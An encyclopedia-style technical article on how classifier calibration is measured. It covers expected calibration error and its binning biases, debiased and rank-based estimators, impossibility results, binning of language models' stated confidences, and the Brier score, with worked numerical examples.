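# Measuring the calibration of classifiers: expected calibration error, the Brier score and the Kuiper metric

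## What it means for a classifier to be calibrated

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, and most classifiers also attach a probability to each prediction. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often its predictions come true, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 80% are right. Several statistics summarize miscalibration as one number. The most common is expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between probability and frequency. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and the Kuiper metric is the range of a running total of the unsquared differences. The three can rank the same classifiers in different orders.

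The idea of calibration developed in weather forecasting. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) traces it to 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to every weather prediction. The review found that experienced weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, while people in most other tasks overestimated how much they knew. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) also concluded, from American forecasting programmes, that forecasters can give reliable probabilities.

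### Confidence, outcome and the calibration curve

Measuring calibration requires two numbers for each case, a confidence and an outcome. The confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the classifier assigns to its prediction. The outcome is 1 if the predicted event happened or the answer was right, and 0 if not. Both are obvious for a weather forecast. For a language model, the benchmark usually determines the outcome, but the confidence can come from several sources, such as the probabilities the model computes for the words of its answer or a percentage it writes when asked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another. Calibration is therefore a property of the confidence method, meaning the way of producing confidences, as much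 as of the model.

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain for the next day every evening, and one evening the forecast is 0.7. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that, whether or not it rains, we can't find out if 0.7 was the true probability for that day. But we can collect all the days with a forecast of 0.7 and count how many were wet. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers it an advantage of calibration that it doesn't rely on the "true" probability of rain on a given day, which he doubts has much practical meaning.

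Repeating the count for every value of the forecast gives the calibration curve, which is the true frequency of outcome 1 as a function of confidence. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the curve is the diagonal, where frequency equals confidence. The classifier is overconfident where the curve is below the diagonal and underconfident where it is above. For example, someone who gives each of many statements a probability of 0.8 is overconfident at 0.8 if only 70% of them are true, and underconfident if 95% are true.

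In symbols, let X be a case, f(X) the confidence for that case and Y its outcome. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

for all cases, apart from exceptions with total probability zero. The left side is the average outcome among all cases with the same confidence as X, and since outcomes are 0 or 1, that average is the frequency of 1s. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, illustrate the stakes with an airline that cancels flights when the forecast probability of severe weather is high. The airline needs an 80% forecast to mean an 80% chance.

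Calibration constrains only the average chance of rain over all days with a forecast of 0.7. Those days may include some when rain was nearly certain and others when it was about as likely as not.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Because of that averaging, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Dawid's example is someone who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove more generally that a classifier is calibrated if it sorts cases into groups by any rule and gives each case the true frequency of its group. A single group yields the constant forecaster, and a separate group for every distinct case yields the ideal one. Typically, infinitely many classifiers between these two also satisfy the equation above.

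A classifier can be right very often and still be far too confident in its predictions. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022) cite deep neural networks as a known example in *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, users can rely on that confidence to identify its likely errors, but they can't do the same with the other model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also reviewed the public reports on nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration.

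That comparison also depends on discrimination, which is how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged, but a calibrated classifier would no longer be calibrated.

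A classifier can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, which gives it perfect calibration and no discrimination. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports language models whose confidences separated right from wrong answers well but had a high ECE.

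Yona and colleagues also measured the effect of weak discrimination, using simulated data that imitate a published, well-calibrated language model. The simulated model is wrong on 25% of questions. If it declines to answer whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off high enough to reduce errors to 5%, it also withholds 52% of its correct answers, despite its good calibration. The AUROC in this simulation was 0.71. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the model still withholds about 28% of its correct answers.

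### More than two classes

The definition so far covers only yes/no events. A classifier that chooses among many classes gives a probability for each class, and there are three common ways to extend the definition to this case.

Top-label calibration requires only that the class with the highest probability be correct as often as that probability implies, so when the probability is 0.6, the class should be correct 60% of the time. Class-wise calibration extends this requirement to every class, so that among all cases to which the classifier gives a 10% chance of being a cat, 10% are cats. Full calibration applies to the whole list of probabilities, so that among all cases that receive exactly the list (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the three classes must occur with frequencies 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

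Vaicenavicius and colleagues give a small example of a classifier that meets the other two definitions but isn't fully calibrated. It has three classes and produces six lists of probabilities equally often, each a different ordering of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Two of the lists give class 1 a probability of 0.1. Class 1 occurs 20% of the time under one of them and never under the other, which averages to the required 10%. The frequencies also average out correctly for every other class and probability, and for the top class, yet all six lists are wrong. The difference can matter for a self-driving car, which may need to drive differently for "90% nothing there, 10% a person" than for "90% nothing there, 10% an animal". A check on the top class alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

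Top-label calibration can mislead even about the top class. Gupta and Ramdas imagine two equally large groups of patients. The classifier predicts disease 1 for one group and disease 2 for the other, always with confidence 0.6. It is right for 20% of the first group and all of the second. Its overall accuracy is 60%, which matches its confidence, but 0.6 is far from the accuracy in either group. A real image classifier had a milder version of this problem. Its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 were right about as often as they should be on average, but about 20% of the time for one predicted class and 90% for another. Gupta and Ramdas therefore want confidence to match accuracy separately for each predicted class, and they reserve the name "top-label calibration" for that stricter condition. Most authors use the name for the looser condition, which averages over the predicted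 classes, or call the looser condition "confidence calibration". Here "top-label calibration" means the looser condition.

Full calibration becomes infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, according to Gupta and Ramdas. Top-label and class-wise calibration avoid this problem because they reduce to yes/no claims. For top-label calibration, the claim is that the prediction is correct, the confidence is the highest predicted probability, and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true. Nearly all calibration work on language models uses this form, as do the definitions and examples below.

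### What a finite sample can show

The calibration curve describes all the cases a classifier might be given, but any measurement of calibration uses only a finite number of them, which causes two difficulties.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities can differ from the observed frequencies by chance. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 0.8, perfect agreement means that 80 of them happen, but the actual count will vary randomly around 80, as *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) notes. The standard deviation is 4, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will quite often see 76 or 84 of the events happen.

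Calibration is also hard to measure because most classifiers output confidences on a continuous scale and almost never produce the same one twice. There is usually at most one case at any exact confidence, and its outcome is 0 or 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a case with confidence 0.7, which is 0.3 away from its outcome if the event happened and 0.7 away if it did not, whatever the true calibration curve looks like. To estimate a frequency, the analyst has to group cases with similar confidences and decide how similar they must be. Wider groups average out more of the noise but hide more of the variation inside them.

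Every calibration metric combines a population quantity, which is a fixed number determined by the classifier and the distribution of cases, with an estimator, which is a procedure for estimating that number from a sample. One population quantity can have many estimators, and some quantities are much harder to estimate than others. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error in estimating the squared form of ECE, which is the average squared gap between confidence and the calibration curve. If the classifier's confidences can take every value in some interval around c, then for any estimator and any sample size, the worst-case error of the estimator's average result is at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.125 at c = 0.5.

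Two invented situations show where the 0.125 comes from. In both, all confidences are very close to 0.5 and never repeat. In the first, every outcome is a fair coin flip, so calibration is nearly perfect and the squared gap is about 0. In the second, each exact confidence always has the same outcome, but the confidences with outcome 1 and those with outcome 0 are mixed together without any pattern. The calibration curve therefore jumps between 0 and 1, and the squared gap is about 0.25. A sample from either situation looks like a series of coin flips, so the estimator has to give about the same answer for both and is off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

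Such a curve is pathological, and the theorem is about the worst case. For any fixed classifier, Chatterjee and Barber's estimator approaches the true value as the sample grows. But no single sample size is large enough for every classifier unless one assumes something about the curve, for instance that it does not fluctuate too much.

Lane counted 82 major metrics that researchers have developed to address these difficulties, with about ten new ones a year since work on miscalibrated deep neural networks revived the subject. He sorts the metrics for classifiers into four families. Point-based metrics, such as the Brier score, average a score for each case. Bin-based metrics, including the usual estimate of ECE, group cases by confidence. Kernel or curve-based metrics fit a smooth calibration curve. Cumulative metrics, such as the Kuiper metric, sort the cases by confidence and track a running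 total. A fifth family is for object detectors, which must locate objects in an image as well as name them.

### Three confidence methods for the same 1,000 answers

To compare the metrics, suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Three methods, A, B and C, all assign confidences to these same answers.

| Method | Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Observed frequency |
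|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.30 | 250 | 100 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.50 | 250 | 100 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.70 | 250 | 200 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.90 | 250 | 200 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.36 | 250 | 75 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.56 | 250 | 125 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.76 | 250 | 175 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.96 | 250 | 225 | 0.9 |

With 250 answers in a group, chance alone would move an observed frequency by two or three percentage points, but the example is simpler if we treat the frequencies as exact.

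Method A is the constant forecaster again, which is calibrated but uninformative. Method B is informative, but its errors alternate: it is underconfident by 0.1 at confidences 0.3 and 0.7, and overconfident by 0.1 at 0.5 and 0.9. Because these errors cancel, its average confidence equals its accuracy, 0.6. Method C is overconfident by 0.06 in every group, so its errors don't cancel.

Method C is the most useful to someone who has time to check 250 of the answers by hand, because its least confident group contains 175 wrong answers. Method B's least confident group contains 150. Method A allows only a random choice of 250 answers, which would contain about 100 wrong ones. Method C is also easier to correct than Method B. Subtracting 0.06 from every confidence puts Method C on the diagonal and keeps its four groups distinct, whereas Method B needs a different correction for each group, which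 leaves only two distinct confidences, 0.4 and 0.8. Method A needs no correction, and adjusting its confidences would not make it more informative.

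## Expected calibration error and the effect of binning

Expected calibration error is the average distance between a classifier's confidence and its calibration curve. With f(X) for the confidence and Y for the outcome, as before, it is

ECE = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |

The inner expectation is the height of the calibration curve at the confidence f(X). The outer expectation averages the absolute gap between this height and f(X) over all cases, so confidences that the classifier gives often count for more. In the example of three confidence methods, Method B is off by 0.1 at every confidence it uses, so its ECE is 0.10.

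This quantity is the population ECE. Papers report an estimate of it, usually computed by grouping predictions into bins. For that reason, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the abbreviation as "estimated calibration error". Some authors square the gaps before averaging, which gives more weight to the largest ones. Squared values are much smaller. For example, a gap of 0.1 everywhere gives an ECE of 0.10 but a squared ECE of 0.01.

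### Computing the binned estimate

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
2. For each bin, compute the average confidence and the observed frequency of outcome 1.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average the differences over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

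In symbols, if bin b holds n_b of the n predictions, with average confidence c_b and observed frequency y_b, then

binned ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | y_b − c_b |

A plot of y_b against c_b is a reliability diagram, and binned ECE is the average vertical distance of its points from the diagonal.

The analyst still has to choose the bins. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale evenly, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. To make equal-count bins (many papers call them equal-mass or adaptive bins), the analyst sorts the predictions by confidence and cuts the list into groups of the same size. Fifteen equal-width bins are the most popular choice, according to Roelofs and colleagues.

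The three methods from the example show how much can depend on this choice.

| Bins | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal-width | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 4 equal-count | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 4 equal-width | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2 equal-count | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

With four equal-count bins, each group of 250 answers has its own bin, and the estimate equals the population ECE. With two equal-count bins, Method B's lower bin contains the answers with confidence 0.3 and 0.5. Their average confidence is 0.4, and 200 of the 500 are right, so the gap is zero. The gap in the upper bin is also zero, because its average confidence and frequency are both 0.8. Method B now looks perfectly calibrated and ranks ahead of Method C instead of behind it. Four equal-width bins also reverse the ranking. Method B's answers with confidence 0.5 lie on the edge between two bins, and in either bin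 they are grouped with answers whose error has the opposite sign. Method C's estimate is 0.06 with all three binnings because all its errors have the same sign.

Papers also differ in how they weight the bins. Most weight each bin by its share of the data, as above. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues weight each bin by its width, so the estimate becomes the area between the observed frequencies and the diagonal. The two methods can give very different results when most confidences fall in a narrow range. Suppose 90% of the predictions fall into the top one of ten equal-width bins, with a gap of 0.02, and the rest are spread over the other nine bins, with gaps of 0.2. Weighting by share gives 0.038 and weighting by width gives 0.182. Someone who mostly sees typical cases will care about the smaller number. The larger one describes calibration across the whole scale, including parts that the classifier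 rarely uses.

With either weighting, a gap of a given size counts the same at every confidence level. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) object to this in *TCE* for rare events such as fraud. A confidence of 0.49 for an event with frequency 0.50 has a gap of 0.01. A confidence of 0.0001 for an event with frequency 0.01 has a slightly smaller gap, though the confidence is too low by a factor of 100. A low ECE for a rare event may therefore only reflect the small scale of the probabilities.

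### Noise raises the estimate and cancellation lowers it

Binned ECE has two biases that work in opposite directions. The upward one comes from chance. Suppose a bin holds n predictions, all with confidence s, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Each outcome is then 1 with probability s and has variance s(1 − s). The observed frequency is the average of n independent outcomes, so its mean is s and its variance is s(1 − s)/n. Since the true gap is zero, that variance is also the expected squared gap:

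E[(y − s)²] = s(1 − s)/n

With 10 predictions at confidence 0.8, the variance of a bin's accuracy is 0.016, and the average absolute gap is about 0.10. A perfectly calibrated classifier with ten such predictions in each bin would therefore get a binned ECE of about 0.10, the same as Method B gets for real miscalibration. The noise does not average out because ECE uses absolute gaps, so bins that are too high by chance and bins that are too low both add to the total.

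More data remove the noise from the estimate only if the number of predictions per bin also grows. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that if the bins become narrower as the sample grows, but the number of predictions per bin stays bounded, the expected estimate does not fall to zero, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. With 20 predictions in every bin, and each bin weighted by its width, the squared estimate settles near 1/120, or 0.008, as the sample grows. Chatterjee and Barber show that the noise adds at most K/n to the expected squared estimate, where K is the number of bins and n the number of predictions. For a calibrated classifier whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they find that the noise adds almost exactly K/(6n) when n is much larger than K. For 1,000 predictions, that is 0.0017 with 10 bins and 0.0083 with 50.

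A simulation can show how large the binned ECE of a perfectly calibrated model can be by chance on a particular data set. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, ran one for Laya, a model that reads a text and gives a probability to each of several listed options. They kept the model's confidences and drew random outcomes 300 times, treating each confidence as the true probability of being correct. In a group of 681 questions, 5% of the simulations had a binned ECE above 0.052. In a group of 25 questions, 5% had a binned ECE above 0.195.

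The downward bias comes from cancellation, as with Method B. If a classifier is underconfident in one part of a bin and overconfident in another, the errors offset each other in the bin's averages. Splitting a bin in two therefore never lowers the estimate on the same data. With unlimited data, and hence no noise, binned ECE never exceeds population ECE and is often smaller. Chatterjee and Barber construct a case in which the calibration curve jumps back and forth between 0.2 above the diagonal and 0.2 below it, 25 times across the scale. The squared ECE is 0.04, but with ten bins the squared binned version is at most 0.016.

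Roelofs and colleagues describe a variant that can reduce cancellation by comparing each prediction's own confidence, instead of the bin's average confidence, with the observed frequency in the bin. They show that it is never lower than the usual expected calibration error. For Method B with two bins, it gives the correct 0.10. But it also counts useful variation as error. Subtracting 0.06 from all of Method C's confidences makes them 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which match their frequencies exactly. With two bins, the variant compares 0.3 and 0.5 with a shared frequency of 0.4, and 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.8, so it reports an error of 0.10 when the true error is zero.

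The best number of bins balances noise against cancellation. Roelofs and colleagues studied this balance by simulation. They fitted a distribution of confidences and a calibration curve to the output of a real image classifier and computed the true error from the two. They then drew many artificial samples, computed binned ECE on each and compared the average with the true error. The standard estimate was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and its bias was largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. It also depended on the calibration curve, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

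In practice, people choose the number of bins by rules of thumb. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, use the square root of the sample size, which gives about 32 bins for 1,000 predictions. Chatterjee and Barber cite a rule that makes the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, which would give about 10 for the same sample if the constant is 1. Posocco and Bonnefoy also replace bins with smooth curves. They estimate the density of the confidences among all predictions and among only those with outcome 1, then use Bayes' rule to get the calibration curve at every point. This removes the jumps at the edges of bins, but the analyst must still choose how much to smooth, which involves the same trade-off.

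### Attempts to correct the estimate

The abbreviation ECE comes from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, credit it with a surge of work on calibrating deep neural networks. In the best-known example, Guo and colleagues (2017) reported that modern networks were poorly calibrated and that a simple fix, temperature scaling, worked surprisingly well on most data sets. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. Many other recalibration methods followed, and their inventors usually compared them by binned ECE, so any bias in the estimate could determine which method seemed best.

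Two papers from 2019 examined that risk. Nixon and colleagues found that binned ECE is sensitive to the number of bins, to the way of forming them and to whether one squares the gaps, and that equal-count bins rank recalibration methods more stably. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analysed a correction for noise. The derivation above shows how it works. In each bin the noise adds about s(1 − s)/n to the squared gap, so one can estimate that amount from the data and subtract it. The corrected squared gap for bin b is

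(y_b − c_b)² − y_b(1 − y_b)/(n_b − 1)

The result can be slightly negative when the true gap is near zero, which is the price of being right on average.

Kumar and colleagues proved that this debiased estimate also needs less data. For a classifier that outputs only B distinct confidences, the ordinary estimate needs a sample roughly proportional to B, while the debiased one needs a sample roughly proportional to the square root of B. Going from 25 to 100 distinct values therefore roughly quadruples the data needed for the ordinary estimate but only doubles it for the debiased one. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) points out that weather researchers had already derived the same formula in 2012. The correction removes only noise, so it cannot recover overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel within a bin.

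Roelofs and colleagues instead choose the number of bins from the data. Their method, ECEsweep, assumes that the calibration curve never falls as confidence rises. It starts with two equal-count bins and increases the number one at a time until some bin has a lower observed frequency than the one before it. It treats that drop as noise and reports the binned ECE for the last number of bins that had no drop.

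One test compared ECEsweep with the standard estimate, which uses equal-width bins, on the task of choosing the recalibration method with the lowest calibration error for each of ten image classifiers. The three methods were temperature scaling, histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin) and isotonic regression (which fits the best non-decreasing step function). The standard estimate identified the best method for 3 of the 10 classifiers, and ECEsweep did so for 7. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the standard estimate did no better than chance on this test.

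Ten classifiers are a small sample, however, and "truly best" is itself an estimate, because the authors had to compute the true error from smooth curves they had fitted to the data. In their simulations, ECEsweep had less bias for miscalibrated classifiers, while the debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated ones. Equal-count bins did better than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried.

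ECEsweep assumes that the calibration curve never falls. Roelofs and colleagues justify this with a theoretical argument about classifiers trained to maximize the likelihood of the correct answers, which does not obviously cover a percentage that a language model writes when asked. The sweep can also go wrong on a curve that never falls if the curve has flat stretches, as Method B's does. Its two lower groups have the same true frequency, 0.4, and so do its two upper groups, 0.8. In a real sample, chance would put both pairs in the right order only about one time in four. Otherwise the sweep would stop at three bins, where Method B's ECE, leaving noise aside, is about 0.03. Method C's is 0.06, so ECEsweep would again rank the two methods in the wrong order.

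### Why every estimate of ECE needs an assumption

Each of these estimators assumes something about the calibration curve, for example that it never falls or that it changes little within a bin. Some assumption is unavoidable because Chatterjee and Barber's lower bound, described earlier, implies that no estimator of squared ECE is accurate for every possible classifier, whatever the sample size. Similar results limit what recalibration can guarantee.

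In 2020 Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas studied procedures that adjust an existing classifier's confidences. As Rossellini and colleagues summarize the result, such a procedure can't guarantee that ECE will approach zero as the amount of data grows unless it maps some different confidences to the same output.

Rossellini and colleagues extended this to finite samples and to any way of producing a classifier. Take a procedure that receives n labelled cases and returns a function that assigns confidences. Suppose the procedure guarantees, for every possible distribution of the data, that the ECE of this function is at most c with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, with a probability of at least

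1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n)/σ²

the function takes no more than n² different values on most cases. Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and σ² measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. In other words, the function must be piecewise constant over most of its range, like a staircase.

A staircase function outputs only a few distinct confidences, so many cases share each one and we can count how often the outcome was 1. A smooth, strictly increasing function doesn't produce this repetition, so the data can't rule out a calibration curve that jumps wildly. Temperature scaling is smooth in this sense, and so is Platt scaling, another common recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve. Neither can come with a guarantee of low ECE that holds for all data, but histogram binning can because it outputs a staircase.

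The formula is informative only for strict guarantees. With n = 1,000 and σ² = 0.1, a guarantee with c = δ = 0.001 implies a staircase with probability at least 0.84. With c = δ = 0.01, the formula gives a negative lower bound, so the theorem implies nothing. Even so, the theorem makes it unlikely that a method can be smooth, guaranteed and free of assumptions at once. Someone who reports a low ECE for a smooth classifier is also assuming, usually without saying so, that its calibration curve is reasonably regular.

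### Comparing neighbouring predictions

Chatterjee and Barber accept that limit and propose rankECE, an estimator that needs only a mild assumption and no choice of bins. It uses the fact that two independent outcomes at the same confidence are enough to estimate a squared gap. If Y and Y′ are two such outcomes at confidence z, the expected value of (Y − z)(Y′ − z) is the squared gap at z.

Suppose two predictions both have confidence 0.8. The product of their errors (outcome minus confidence) is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if both are right, 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 if only one is, and 0.64 if both are wrong. If the true frequency is 0.8, these cases have probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the average product is 0. If the true frequency is 0.7, the probabilities are 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, and the average is 0.01, the square of the 0.1 gap between confidence and frequency. The product has no upward bias,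 unlike the absolute gap in a small bin, because its negative values offset its positive ones.

In real data, predictions seldom have exactly the same confidence, so rankECE uses predictions with neighbouring confidences instead and has no parameters to tune. It sorts the predictions by confidence, subtracts each confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and divides the sum of the products by the number of predictions.

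Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE is never above the squared population ECE, so rankECE can't overstate miscalibration on average. They also prove that, for samples of at least four, this expected value is zero only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, whereas the binned version can be zero for a miscalibrated classifier, as it was for Method B with two bins. The expected value falls short of the squared population ECE by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of the gap, meaning the sum of all its rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. If the gap rises and falls by a total of 2, the shortfall with 1,000 predictions is at most 0.003. Apart from a term of 4K/n, rankECE is on average at least as high as the squared binned ECE for any fixed set of K bins, and therefore at least as close to the squared population ECE.

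The impossibility result applies to rankECE. In the earlier example of a calibration curve that jumps between 0 and 1 without any pattern, neighbours carry no information about each other, so rankECE is near zero although the squared ECE is about 0.25. The bound allows a shortfall this large because V is very large for such a curve.

rankECE is also subject to sampling error. Without assumptions about the classifier, the authors can guarantee with 95% probability that rankECE from 1,000 predictions lies within about 0.097 of its expected value. This margin is almost ten times Method B's squared ECE of 0.01, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 93,000 predictions. The typical error is much smaller. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread confidences, the authors' large-sample formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.006 at 1,000 predictions. This still exceeds Method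 C's squared ECE of 0.0036, so calibration errors of that size would be hard to detect in such a sample.

RankECE did better than binning in the paper's experiments. The simulations used calibration curves ranging from a simple parabola to one that oscillates faster and faster, and compared rankECE with the squared binned estimate under four rules for choosing the number of bins. RankECE approached the true value quickly in all cases. Using ten bins failed on the oscillating curves, and using one bin per 20 predictions left a persistent upward bias. The square-root and cube-root rules eventually worked, but needed much larger samples when the curve was complicated.

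They then took four pretrained language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, and drew 100 samples of Amazon reviews at each sample size, from 100 to 10,000 reviews. RankECE was closer to the reference value for all four models. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and badly for the other two, and an analyst could not have determined from a single sample which case applied. The reference value was a debiased binned estimate on 50,000 reviews, so it approximated the true value well but still depended on bins.

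The basic formula assumes that no two confidences are equal, though an appendix extends it to ties. Ties are normal when a language model writes its confidence as a number.

### Binning the confidences of language models

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer questions, then state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions, averaged over three benchmarks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68%. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

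When reports bunch like this, most equal-width bins are empty or nearly so. Matsubara and colleagues note that, for any classifier with bunched confidences, the crowded bin's frequency is close to the overall accuracy and the frequencies in the sparse bins are unreliable. The position of a bin edge also matters more, because moving it slightly can shift many identical reports from one bin to another.

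Dai and Wang measured how the number of bins affects ECE for GPT-5.2 on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They describe the difference between 10 and 20 equal-width bins as up to about 13%, but the difference in their full results is larger. ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, a rise of 24% between 10 and 20 bins. Going from 10 to 20 bins splits every bin in half, so the estimate could only rise or stay the same. For example, answers with confidence 0.95 and 1.00 share a bin when there are 10 bins but not when there are 20.

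The kind of bin mattered even more than the number. The study also asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, and these are the ECE values on MMLU with ten bins of each kind:

| Model | Confidence scale | Equal-width bins | Equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0 to 100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0 to 20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

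The answers and reports are the same across each row, so the differences come only from the binning. Dai and Wang emphasize that the 0 to 20 scale has the lowest ECE with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, and conclude that their ranking of scales doesn't depend on the number of bins. But in the table, the size of the advantage depends heavily on the kind of bin. With equal-width bins, the shorter scale lowers ECE by 0.028 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.033 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. With equal-count bins, it lowers ECE by only 0.003 for each. The ECE advantage is therefore weak evidence about calibration, though this doesn't affect their main argument for the shorter scale, which is based on a measure of discrimination.

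When a model reports only a few distinct confidence values, an analyst can give each value its own bin. Overconfidence at one value then can't cancel underconfidence at another. Differences among answers with the same reported confidence can still cancel, but ECE ignores those by definition. Values that the model seldom uses will still have very few answers, so the noise remains, and it makes sense to use the debiased formula as well.

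Khan and Misri found a ranking that depended less on the binning. In November 2026 they compared Laya's original confidences with two recalibrated versions on 1,065 questions. One version used temperature scaling and the other used isotonic regression. They fitted both methods separately for each group of questions of the same type with a similar number of options. The table gives the ECE averaged over the groups.

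| Bins | Original | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width | 0.133 | 0.065 | 0.096 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.143 | 0.073 | 0.108 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.149 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.156 | 0.090 | 0.116 |
| 10 equal-count | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.105 |

Temperature scaling comes first and the original confidences last in every row. The gap between the original and either recalibrated version is at least 0.035, which is larger than most of the changes from one row to another. The order of the two recalibration methods is less certain. Khan and Misri fitted each method on four fifths of the questions, applied it to the remaining fifth, and rotated until every question had a new confidence. When they repeated this with ten different random divisions of the questions, using ten equal-width bins, isotonic regression averaged 0.074 and temperature scaling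 0.078, with standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.006. Temperature scaling's lead under all five binning rules could therefore be due to how the questions were divided. The questions were also synthetic, with labels from another language model, so the result may not carry over to real use.

In the same study, the original confidences had an ECE of 0.073 over all 1,065 questions, about half the average over the groups. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five, and these errors partly cancelled in the total. No choice of bins would separate them, because population ECE itself averages over all questions with the same confidence. Temperature scaling with a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173, since the two groups needed opposite corrections. However, the group average counts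 each of the four groups equally, even though two of them, with 89 and 25 questions, had ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model could have reached by chance.

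## The Brier score and its decomposition

The Brier score compares each confidence directly with its own outcome, so computing it requires neither bins nor an estimate of the calibration curve. For n predictions with confidences f_i and outcomes y_i, it is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (f_i − y_i)²

A confidence of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A classifier that always reports 0.5 gets 0.25, whether its answers are right or wrong.

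Glenn W. Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in 1950. His version adds up the squared differences over all the classes, and Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, still uses it for image classifiers. For a yes/no event it gives exactly twice the number above, so scores from two papers may not be on the same scale.

### Why an honest forecaster gets the best score

Suppose an event has true probability p and a forecaster reports the confidence c. The squared difference is (1 − c)² if the event happens and c² if it doesn't, so its expected value is

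p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Multiplying out both sides confirms the equality. The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p. Reporting the true probability therefore gives a lower expected score than any other report. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.8 gives 0.22 and reporting 1 gives 0.30.

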